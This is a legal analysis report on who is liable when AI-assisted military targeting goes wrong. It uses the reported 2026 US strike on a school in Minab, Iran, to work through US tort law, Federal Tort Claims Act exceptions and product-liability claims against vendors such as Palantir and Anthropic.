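# Legal Responsibility of AI Vendors and Militaries for Targeting Harms

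## How a commercial AI model enters a targeting decision

Courts have rules for what happens when a weapon bought from a private company fails. AI targeting software is a newer kind of purchase that helps people decide what to hit. When it contributes to a wrong decision, the blame could fall on the agencies that kept the intelligence, the officers who approved the strike or the companies that supplied the software. The question is which of them is legally responsible for a *targeting harm*, meaning death, injury or damage that a military strike causes to people or things that were not lawful or intended targets.

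A *developer*, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains the AI model. An *integrator* builds the model into a military system, as the data company Palantir has done with the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for targeting. This report uses *vendor* for both when the difference does not matter. The main vendors and the leading court cases on military contractors are American, so US law takes up most of the subject.

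The running example is the US strike of 28 February 2026 on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Reporters and officials disagree about whether AI was involved. Their disagreement is easier to follow if you know how a building gets onto a target list and who handles it afterwards.

### From the database to the strike

A fixed military site usually becomes a target years before anyone attacks it. Two agencies do most of this work: the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies satellite imagery. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official described specialised analysts designating a building long in advance, under layers of oversight.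 After that, the target's entry may go unreviewed until a commander considers a strike.

The authoritative record sits in a database called MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. An automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times. (The former official in the Reader Supported News account speaks instead of agencies building target databases on Maven itself. For a lawyer the difference could matter a good deal, since it bears on whose software held the bad record.)

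The regional command, which for Iran is US Central Command (CENTCOM), also keeps a target list. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) describes a list that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Military experts told Albergotti that the Minab building would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school.

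The next stage is the integrator's software, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System. The fullest public description of it is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Maven gathers intelligence feeds onto a single map; the version used by US Central Command (CENTCOM) drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models detect possible targets in live drone or satellite video and draw a yellow box around them. A user can select a target, see which strike aircraft or other weapons are nearby, compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result, all in one program. Palantir did not make everything in it. Under an arrangement dating from 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) was in charge of producing the computer-vision models, so when one of those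 models mislabels a building, the government may have to answer for the model.

The developer enters through a separate layer. Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects Maven to a large language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. CSIS reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, has filled that place so far, because Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, under a partnership with Palantir that the companies announced in November 2024. (Anthropic and the Pentagon have since fallen out over the terms of use in their contract.)

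Analysts are responsible for checking the labels that the AI produces before a strike. In the final 24 to 48 hours, Albergotti writes, human reviewers look over the targets again, and if something seems off they can ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. An optional procedure called target vetting tests whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A commander then decides whether to strike, and has a duty to distinguish military objects from civilian ones.

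This whole process is now fast. In a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but it gives no error rate. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, is doubtful. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have so little time to review each package that mistakes are bound to follow.

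### What the language model does, and what it does not do

Claude's known role in this chain is mostly to read documents. Albergotti reports that it scans and summarises them and feeds the results into Maven. CSIS, drawing on Palantir's unpublished documentation, describes three tools. One lets users run analyses on documents they upload, another offers interactive assistants with access to an organisation's information, and a third lets people build small functions on top of the language model without writing code. A former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA said that language models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts develop possible courses of action.

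Ranking is harder to attribute to the language model. Albergotti says that Maven, not Claude, can suggest targets and help staff set priorities, and CSIS describes a recommendation algorithm that ranks the aircraft or weapons available for a strike. Neither source describes Claude drafting target files. But software that answers questions about a stack of documents could clearly write the first draft of a target file, and a false sentence in that draft would be a serious matter, so a litigant would have good reason to find out whether Claude is used this way.

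Claude does not keep the official target database or approve strikes. Some press accounts gave it a larger role. The Decoder, for example, reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One (2026) objected to such accounts because Claude is one component of a much larger system, and Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) also called one depiction of Claude's role inaccurate. The narrower description seems better supported. The Decoder's figure appears to be Maven's total for the day, attributed to Claude.

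Even a narrow role can be important. An analyst with a few minutes per target may read only the summary, and if it omits the line identifying the site as a school, the analyst has no reason to search the documents for it. There is no public evidence that this happened at Minab.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and its building had once been part of that base. Satellite images show the two sharing a site in 2013. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The strike came on a school day, according to a reconstruction by the news agency AP. At about 9:40, news arrived that bombs were falling on Tehran, and staff started phoning parents to fetch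 their children. Some of the children were still waiting when munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound, including the school.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The safest to use is 157, because Airwars, a London group that documents civilian casualties, identified that many victims by name, 123 of them children. AP reports Airwars's overall range as 157 to 168 dead, with 95 to 111 injured. O'Connor, in Newsweek, gives 156 dead, including 120 children, and Defense One gives 175. The highest count is from Iranian state media, which reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. AP, however, gives 168 as state media's figure for all the dead.

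Reports are fairly consistent about the origin of the error. By 11 March, The Washington Post (2026) had reported, citing sources, that the US military carried out the strike and that the likely cause was an intelligence error on the target list. The DIA's data still showed the school building as part of the base. Forecast International, working from a New York Times report, concluded that some of the data was about ten years out of date, while The Decoder, citing the same newspaper, says the imagery was seven years old. If both are right, the imagery was taken after the fence was built, and the building's label was out of date.

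According to The Decoder, an analyst recorded the changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. A US official gave AP a similar account, saying that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but the discovery was not shared widely enough between agencies.

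Cohen's sources also say that the databases carried warnings that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for the sake of "expediency" as they rushed to produce targets for the opening of the war. On this account, the commanders did not know about the school but did know that the intelligence was old, which would help a plaintiff's case.

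There were also fewer people to catch the mistake. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut back the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told AP that the cuts ended its work updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites.

### The dispute over AI's part

Democracy Now! reported that by the end of March the Pentagon was looking into whether Maven had played a role. Albergotti had already reported that former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed the humans who compile target lists. They said AI would probably have avoided the error, since an internet search or a closer look at the imagery would have revealed the school. They added that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The Minab base was a *deliberate* target, meaning one that planners select in advance.

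The opposite case came in September, when Bloomberg published an investigation based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg piece, reports that the investigators found four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, which was doing work that used to take human analysts hours. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) identifies the AI as Palantir's system. Both headlines overstate the finding. The investigators listed over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, and people can rely too much on a system that works exactly as its makers intended.

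Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike, and that the use did not breach the company's policies because a human makes the final decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). Others at the company may know more than he does. But if a developer cannot find out what its model did on a classified network, it cannot fix a fault there and would find it hard to defend itself if accused of one.

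The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Albergotti's sources explain where the error came from, while Bloomberg's findings help more to explain why nobody caught it. A human analyst could have mislabelled the building, and a fast, smooth system could have discouraged anyone from checking. Semafor's sources spoke in March, before the reports about bypassed warnings, and their claim that AI would have spotted the school is an untested guess. Bloomberg had sources inside the review, but they are anonymous and the document is secret. On present evidence, the role of stale data is close to established, reliance on Maven is plausible, and an error by Claude is speculation.

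The review could settle much of this, but it was still unreleased when O'Connor wrote on 26 November 2026. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress, and CENTCOM has held it since. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. As of early July, the military had also not ordered the usual third stage of its damage assessment, a full examination of all the intelligence. Cohen's sources called that unprecedented for such a prominent strike; a US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. President Trump has said there may never be a conclusive report.

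### Four faults

The Minab reporting suggests four ways a strike like this can go wrong. They can occur together, but a different party is at fault in each, and a legal rule that lets a victim recover for one may bar recovery for another.

**Stale government data** is a government agency's intelligence record that no longer matches the place it describes when the military plans the strike. The DIA's entry for the school building is a clear example. No vendor wrote that entry, and if stale data were the only cause of the harm, the vendors would have a good defense to almost any claim.

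**Model error** is a false or misleading output that an AI model produces from inputs good enough to support a correct one. A vision model might label a school bus as a missile launcher, or a language model might leave out an analyst's note when summarising a file. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures are old and concern object recognition, so they are weak evidence about Claude or about Maven in 2026. Nobody has produced evidence of a model error at Minab.

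**Integration error** is a failure in the way a system joins databases, models and users that keeps correct information from reaching the person who needs it. The handling of the 2019 note looks like an example. But the tool and the database that should have exchanged the note both belonged to the government's intelligence apparatus, and whether Palantir had any duty to connect them depends on contracts that are not public. Palantir's responsibility for the warnings similarly depends on whether Maven's screen showed the approving officer that the record was old or the warning stayed in the database. Palantir's position is weaker if the screen hid the warning than if the officer saw it and clicked past, because the officer could then testify that it was displayed.

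Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. A missing safeguard may therefore be the military's choice rather than the integrator's mistake.

**Unchecked human reliance** means accepting a record or an AI output without the check that would have exposed the error. Commanders who bypass warnings about a record's age commit this fault whether or not they use AI. The over-reliance on Maven that Bloomberg reported is the same fault involving software. It is the one most likely to lead to an argument about shared blame, because a vendor can foresee that hurried people will trust a display that presents its output as certain.

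### The legal ideas involved

A *tort claim* is a civil suit for compensation for wrongful harm, usually under the law of a US state. In the most common kind, negligence, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty to take care, failed to meet it, and caused the injury as a result. A related kind, product liability, concerns defects in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. A Minab family suing Palantir would need to identify something wrong with Maven and show that the missile would not have hit the school without it. Whether they could do so depends largely on which of the four faults occurred. For example, if stale data would have led to the strike on the school whatever software the military used, the claim could fail on causation.

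*Sovereign immunity* is the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent. The United States consented to some suits over wrongs by federal employees in the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) of 1946, with exceptions that include claims arising out of the combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war. A court could therefore dismiss a case even if the Pentagon admitted every fact in Cohen's report. A private company does not get this immunity merely by selling to the government, and has to argue for some protection of its own.

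*Preemption* is the displacement of state law, including tort law, by federal law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a court must set aside a state rule that conflicts with it. Military contractors argue in their defence that war is a federal matter, and that a state jury would interfere in it by deciding whether a contractor was careless enough with a targeting system to owe damages. If the argument succeeds, the victim loses without any ruling on whether the system was defective. The Supreme Court took up preemption for military contractors in 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor*, a wounded soldier's suit over a suicide bombing at a US base in Afghanistan, so earlier legal writing on the subject needs checking against that decision.

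*State responsibility* is the body of international rules on when a state answers for a breach of its obligations and what it then owes. The conduct must count as the state's own, which lawyers call *attribution*, and it must breach an obligation the state has under international law. Attribution is easy for Minab because a country's armed forces are part of the state, so their acts are the state's acts whatever software they were using. Breach is contested, and *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum 2026) examines whether the strike violated the law of war. A responsible state owes reparation, but normally to another state, so the families would depend on Iran to bring the claim and on there being a forum to hear it.

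A lawyer for those families would have to work through the following questions, roughly in this order:

1. Can they sue the United States for a mistaken strike?
2. If not, can they prove a tort claim against the developer or the integrator?
3. Does the vendor have a defence because the government approved the product or authorised the work?
4. Does it have a defence because the harm arose from combat?
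5. Would a claim for war crimes, or a suit in another country's courts, do any better?
6. What does the United States owe under international law, and to whom?
7. If somebody does have to pay, do contracts, indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) or insurance move the bill to someone else?
8. Do vendors, after all that, still have a financial reason to make their systems safer?
9. What could Congress, the Pentagon or the vendors change?

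## Suing the United States for a mistaken strike

The United States is the obvious defendant for the Minab families because its forces fired the missiles and it can pay any judgment. But whether the families can sue it depends on the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA).

### What the Act allows

Before 1946, a person injured by a federal employee's carelessness had to ask Congress for a *private bill*, a law that paid one claimant. Congress considered more than 1,700 of these bills in 1939 and 1940. The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) moved these claims to federal judges, who normally hear them without a jury.

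*The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (Contino and Kuersten, 2023), a guide for members of Congress, explains that the Act lets people bring ordinary state-law tort claims against the United States for what its employees do carelessly or wrongfully on the job, if a private person would be liable for the same conduct. The Act does not create new kinds of wrong. The government paid about $525 million under it in fiscal year 2022, and an appeals court once upheld an award of more than $100 million to men wrongly imprisoned because of FBI misconduct.

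According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, a claimant must first file with the responsible agency within two years, and then has six months to sue if the agency denies the claim. For the Minab strike, the two-year deadline is the end of February 2028.

The Act covers only the acts of government employees, such as soldiers and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts. It excludes independent contractors, so the United States is not liable under the Act for a mistake by Palantir or Anthropic. A claimant might argue that a company's engineers were in effect government employees, but courts usually look for detailed government control over the day-to-day work, which would be hard to show for a software supplier.

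An AI model is not an employee either. A family suing over something Claude wrote would have to identify a federal employee who used it carelessly. The computer-vision models in Maven are different because a government agency, the NGA, was in charge of producing them. If NGA staff trained one carelessly, the families would at least meet the requirement that a federal employee was careless.

Plaintiffs would then have to get past more than a dozen exceptions in the U.S. Code's *§ 2680. Exceptions*. If any one applies, the court has no jurisdiction and must dismiss the claim.

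### The discretionary-function exception

Section 2680(a) preserves immunity for claims based on "a discretionary function or duty", "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Courts first ask whether a federal statute, regulation or policy required the employee to take a specific action. If so, the employee had no discretion and the exception does not apply. If the employee had a choice, courts then ask whether it was the kind of choice that involves public policy, such as weighing safety against cost. If it was, the government is immune.

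The discretionary function exception is meant to stop judges from second-guessing policy through tort suits, and it protects some very harmful decisions. Contino and Kuersten list cases about radiation, asbestos and Agent Orange in which the government used it successfully. The exception does not cover ordinary carelessness. The Supreme Court's example, in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), was an official who causes a car crash while driving on government business. The exception does not apply there because the constant choices involved in driving are not about policy.

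Whether the discretionary function exception bars a claim can depend heavily on whether the government's rules required an action or only allowed it. In *Rich v. United States*, prison officials did not separate an inmate from the gang members who stabbed him. Federal rules allowed them to separate inmates but did not require it, so the claim failed. In *Sanders v. United States*, survivors of the 2015 Charleston church shooting sued over a background check that had let the gunman buy his weapon. They alleged that the FBI's examiner had skipped steps required by the agency's procedures, and the court held that the exception did not apply.

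If the strike relied on stale government data, the families would need an order like the one in *Sanders*. The exception would probably cover decisions about how often to review old targets and how many analysts to assign, because those decisions involve budgets and priorities. But if a standing instruction required any analyst who spotted a school to correct the official target record, an analyst would have had no discretion to write a note in another tool instead.

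The same question arises about the commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings that their intelligence was old and relied on it unchecked. If their orders required them to verify such records, they broke those orders. If verification was up to them, they were trading accuracy for speed in wartime, which is the sort of judgement the exception protects. Target vetting was an optional procedure, which helps the government.

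The exception probably also covers an integration error, such as not connecting the software in the 2019 note to the target database, since that looks like a decision about what to build and buy. The government would have a harder time applying the exception to model error. An NGA employee who mislabelled training images through inattention was not making policy, and resembles the careless driver.

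The families could also argue that the law of war left no discretion, because it requires commanders to take feasible precautions to check what they are attacking. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had failed to do this at Minab, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). But I don't expect this to persuade many American judges.

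What counts as feasible is a matter of judgement. Just Security's *Can the U.S. Government Be Sued for Wrongful Death*, which analyses a different military case, warns that a court may hesitate to find conduct non-discretionary based on international law alone.

The nearest domestic parallel to Minab is *Martin v. United States*. In 2017 an FBI team raided the wrong house in suburban Atlanta, and the agent in charge blamed his GPS device. The Supreme Court revived the family's suit in 2025 but left the lower courts to reconsider whether the discretionary-function exception shields the government from liability for such a mistake. The exception might defeat the Minab claim, but the outcome would depend on orders that are probably classified.

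### The combatant-activities exception

Section 2680(j) is a better defence for the government. It excludes claims "arising out of the combatant activities of the military or naval forces" in "time of war". Courts read *combatant activities* to include more than shooting. In *Johnson v. United States* (1948), where Navy ships had polluted a clam farm, an appeals court said the phrase also covers work that is necessary to hostilities and directly connected with them, such as supplying ammunition to ships in a battle. The clam farmer could sue because the ships were not doing such work.

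A missile strike is plainly combat. The families might reply that Congress had not declared war on Iran, but courts have not required a declaration. In *Koohi v. United States*, an appeals court applied the exception without one to claims over an Iranian airliner that a US warship shot down. Hostilities that began with more than 1,000 targets in a day are also hard to describe as anything but war.

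Plaintiffs could make the cleverer argument that their claim doesn't arise out of combat, because the DIA failed to correct the record in peacetime, years before the strike, and the failure was at least partly by civilian staff. A claim about bad record-keeping in 2019 probably does arise out of combat in 2026, since the record did no harm until the military used it to aim a missile, but the point is open to argument.

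### The foreign-country exception

Section 2680(k) excludes "any claim arising in a foreign country", so it would defeat the Minab claim by itself, whichever of the four faults caused the strike.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the words "foreign country" in the Federal Tort Claims Act their ordinary meaning in *United States v. Spelar* (1949), a case about a death at an American air base in Newfoundland. The United States held the base on a long lease, but the Act's exception for claims arising in a foreign country barred the suit because the land was under another country's sovereignty. Congress had not wanted the government's liability to depend on foreign law.

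For decades afterwards, some courts let claimants injured abroad sue despite the exception if the careless planning or supervision had happened in the United States. The Supreme Court rejected this *headquarters doctrine* in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). US drug agents had arranged for Mexicans to seize a doctor, Humberto Alvarez-Machain, in Mexico and bring him to Texas. An appeals court let him sue the United States because the agents had planned the operation in California. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the exception covers every injury suffered in a foreign country, wherever the wrongful act took place. It reasoned that otherwise lawyers could trace almost any accident abroad to a bad decision at home, leaving the exception with very little effect.

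### Relying on AI at a desk in the United States

Under *Sosa*, the use of AI would not change the outcome. Suppose that an analyst in Virginia read a summary by Claude that omitted the school, and passed the target on without opening the documents. The careless act happened entirely in Virginia, but the children died in Iran, so the foreign-country exception still bars the claim. The exception also bars a claim that Pentagon officials should never have bought the software, and such a purchase is in any case a typical discretionary function.

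Two justices in *Sosa* would have asked where the last significant wrongful act or omission occurred, rather than where the injury did. Under that test, an analyst's mistake in Virginia might matter, but the families would have to show that it was more significant than everything that followed, including a commander's approval and the launch.

The place of injury can change the answer, however. If the same analyst's mistake sent a missile into a house in Nevada during an exercise, neither the foreign-country exception nor the combatant-activities exception would apply. The case would depend on whether the discretionary-function exception applied, and the government could owe substantial damages if the analyst had skipped a mandatory check.

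Different rules apply to injuries at sea. In January 2026, relatives of two Trinidadian men killed in a US strike on a boat sued the government in Massachusetts. Raymond (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Trump administration sued over 2 deaths in boat strike off Venezuela's coast*, that they called the killings murder. Just Security explains that they relied on the Suits in Admiralty Act rather than the FTCA. That Act is a separate consent to maritime claims and has no foreign-country exception. It has no discretionary-function exception either, but several appeals courts, including the one that covers Massachusetts, have read one into it.

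The Minab families might try something similar. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) identifies the weapons as Tomahawks, which the Navy launches from ships and submarines. A 1948 statute extends maritime law to injuries that a vessel on the water causes on land. This creative claim would probably fail. Iranian claimants suing over a naval vessel would have to show that Iran lets Americans bring similar suits, and the government would ask the court to read the combatant-activities exception into the maritime statutes.

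Judges can also decline such cases under the *political question* doctrine, which keeps courts out of decisions that belong to the elected branches. In *El-Shifa*, an appeals court used the doctrine to avoid judging a president's decision to bomb a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan. Another court relied on both the doctrine and the discretionary-function exception to dismiss a suit over a fisherman who died when NATO forces attacked the hijacked ship where pirates were holding him hostage.

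### Service members hit by friendly fire

An AI targeting error could also kill the military's own people. In 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Iraq mistook a Navy jet for an enemy missile and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

American service members cannot sue the United States for injuries like this, even if they happen at home in peacetime. The rule comes from *Feres v. United States* (1950), which decided three cases, including one about a soldier who died in a barracks fire in New York. The Supreme Court held that the FTCA does not cover injuries that arise out of military service or happen in the course of it. The Act does not state this exception, but the Court inferred it from the special relationship between soldiers and the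 government and from the benefits Congress already provides. Later decisions added that lawsuits would damage military discipline.

Judges and scholars have criticised *Feres* for decades, partly because the Act's combatant-activities exception suggests that Congress expected soldiers to be able to sue over other injuries. Congress narrowed the doctrine slightly in 2019 by letting service members file administrative claims for malpractice in military hospitals. Ending *Feres* might change little for friendly-fire deaths, since the combatant-activities exception would usually bar those claims anyway.

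Service members' families have one advantage over the Minab families, because they receive a $100,000 death gratuity and other benefits without having to prove fault.

### The officers and analysts themselves

Federal law also bars the families from bringing tort claims against the commander who approved the strike or the analyst who failed to correct the record. The Westfall Act, a 1988 amendment to the FTCA, replaces any tort claim against a federal employee for acts in the course of the job with a claim against the United States. Once the Attorney General certifies that the acts were part of the job, the United States becomes the defendant and all the FTCA's exceptions apply.

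The employee stays immune even if an exception leaves the claimant with nobody to sue. The Supreme Court held this in *United States v. Smith* (1991), where parents blamed an Army doctor in Italy for their baby's brain damage. The foreign-country exception barred their claim against the government, and the Westfall Act barred the one against the doctor. The same rules would prevent a family from Minab from suing either the government or the employee.

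The Westfall Act does not bar suits against officials for violating the Constitution. But in *Hernández v. Mesa* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to let the parents of a Mexican teenager bring such a suit against the US border agent who had shot him across the border. That agent fired from American soil at a boy a short distance away, so a suit against an officer who approved a target in Iran would have little chance of succeeding.

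### Payments without a lawsuit

Two older statutes let the military pay claims out of court. The Military Claims Act covers injuries that the armed forces cause, and the Foreign Claims Act covers injuries to people who live in foreign countries. Under the Army's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, the foreign-country exclusion does not apply to claims under either statute, which removes the families' biggest problem under the FTCA, but the exclusion for combatant activities still applies.

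The Foreign Claims Act rules out claims that result directly or indirectly from US combat. It makes an exception for some aircraft accidents on the way to or from a mission, but that would not cover the Minab strike, where the missiles hit what the planners had aimed at. The Act also excludes citizens of a country at war with the United States unless officials decide that the claimant is friendly. If the military denies a claim, the claimant generally cannot appeal to a court.

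That leaves *condolence payments*, also called ex gratia payments, which the military can make without admitting fault. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the military paid more than $29 million in Iraq and Afghanistan from 2003 to 2006, usually with a limit of $2,500 per death. A 2019 law authorised up to $3 million a year for these payments worldwide. The Pentagon paid none of it in 2020, although it acknowledged killing civilians that year.

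If the Pentagon spent a full year's $3 million on Minab, that would come to about $19,000 for each of the 157 people Airwars identified. Even that much seems unlikely, because commanders have usually made condolence payments where US troops were trying to keep local people's goodwill, and no US commander in Iran is in that position. Amnesty International USA called in June for reparations for the families, but no law requires the Pentagon to make condolence payments.

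### The claims over Minab so far

Iran says litigation has begun. On 22 November, *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reported that the government had submitted evidence to courts in all five countries. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, cited Majid Ansari, Iran's vice president for legal affairs, as saying that some suits had been filed and officials were still registering others. Israel National News' *Iran says it is suing US, Jordan, and Gulf states* (2026) also relayed Ansari's account. Neither Sputnik nor Israel National News names an American court, gives a case number, or mentions the administrative claim that must come before an FTCA suit. The American case is best treated as an announcement until a court record appears.

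The proceedings in Iran are further along. Press TV's *'They never came home'* (2026) reported that bereaved families and survivors spoke at a first civil hearing in Tehran. An Iranian judicial official claims that the country's courts have awarded nearly $300 billion in total against the United States and seized some American assets and vessels. Plaintiffs may win easily in these courts, but the courts cannot seize most US government property.

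In the United States, the families have no realistic claim against the government or the human who, according to Amodei, made the final decision.

The vendors have less protection from lawsuits than the government does. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) confirmed that the combatant-activities exception does not itself apply to suits against contractors, although a contractor may still have other defences. The families therefore have good reason to sue Palantir or Anthropic, even if they mostly blame the military.

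## Proving a tort claim against the vendor

A suit against Palantir or Anthropic would start as an ordinary tort case. Federal law gives military contractors special defences, but *Hencely v. Fluor* weakened one of them. Whether the families could win on the merits therefore matters more now. They would probably claim negligence, design defect and failure to warn together, because they need to win on only one.

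### What the families would have to prove

Negligence requires a duty of care, carelessness, causation and a loss. Palantir has no contract with anyone in Minab, but for about a century American courts have not required a contract to find a duty of care. A company generally owes reasonable care to people whom its conduct foreseeably endangers.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida considered a mother's suit over the suicide of her teenage son, who had grown attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* reports that the judge held that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control. Anthropic would dispute that it was in such a position, since it has little control over a model running on the Pentagon's classified network. Palantir would have more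 trouble making that argument, because analysts work in its software.

The next question is what a careful company would have done, especially in testing. Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that the leading AI companies' safety tests leave out military decision support. (Sarah Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team.) They add that companies mostly test models in static conditions, which reveal little about how people will use them under pressure. Pointing out that competitors don't test for this either would be a weak defense for a vendor. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios, even though hardly any tugs carried them.

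A design-defect claim concerns the product itself, so in principle the families would not have to prove carelessness. In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), a case about raw asbestos, the Supreme Court of California restated the state's two tests. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Ordinary consumers have no expectations about targeting software, so a court would almost certainly weigh dangers against benefits.

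Many states also require the plaintiff to show a safer design that the company could have used. For example, Maven could have kept a building off a strike list until somebody opened a recent image of it. The Pentagon may have supplied some evidence that safer designs are possible. Shoker and Dorsey cite its claim that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence built a "civilian environment layer" for Maven. Palantir would answer that extra checks take time, which a commander under attack may not have, but the Minab base was a fixed site that had been on file for years.

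Courts also recognise *manufacturing defects*, flaws that make one unit differ from what the maker intended, such as a soda bottle that explodes. A court would probably treat a single false summary as a design problem instead, because every copy of a model is the same and the false sentence comes from the model running as its developer built it.

For failure to warn, the families must show that the vendor knew or could have known of a danger, that it could have given a warning, and that the lack of one caused the harm. The Minab families could fail to prove causation. According to Cohen's sources, senior commanders had already bypassed warnings that their intelligence was old, and Palantir's lawyers would argue that another warning would not have changed what they did.

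### Whether a model served over a network is a product

A design-defect claim requires a product, and the Pentagon received no physical object when it started using Claude. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, defines a product as tangible personal property, plus other things that people distribute and use in a sufficiently similar way.

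In *Garcia*, the judge treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims that arose from its ideas or expressions. Goldman, a critic of the ruling, calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point about language models, since their main function is to produce words. If Claude leaves the school out of a summary, the omission could be a design defect or a fault in the content.

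*Garcia* will not resolve the matter. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* records that Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the reasoning. Defendants are still contesting it. In Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026), Google argues that chatbots' changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability. The next important ruling may come from California, where the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought several suits against OpenAI before one court but put challenges to the complaints on hold.

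An older line of cases about maps may help the families more than the chatbot suits do. Courts have long refused to treat the contents of books as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms, and an appeals court rejected their product claim against the publisher. But the court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. Maven's map of targets looks much more like an aeronautical chart than a mushroom encyclopedia, but a stand-alone summary by Claude is harder to classify.

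The families could also avoid the problem by suing for negligence, which does not require a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a California jury's verdict in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed features that harmed young users. False output can also lead to liability in other ways. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July a Delaware judge allowed a defamation suit over statements by Google's Bard chatbot to go ahead. A Minab family could not sue for defamation, but the ruling suggests that judges will not excuse a company merely because software generated the statement.

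### When a trained officer approves the strike

Even if the missile would not have hit the school without the vendor's fault, the families must still show that the fault was connected closely enough to the deaths for a court to hold the vendor responsible. Lawyers call this requirement *legal cause* or *proximate cause*.

A vendor will likely argue that it did not legally cause the harm because a trained officer reviewed and approved the target. Another person's later decision can end the first party's responsibility, and lawyers then call that decision a *superseding cause*. But a later mistake usually does not have this effect if it was foreseeable, especially if the risk of that mistake is what made the first party's conduct careless. If a display is dangerous because hurried people will believe it, an officer's hurried reliance on it is unlikely to relieve the vendor of liability.

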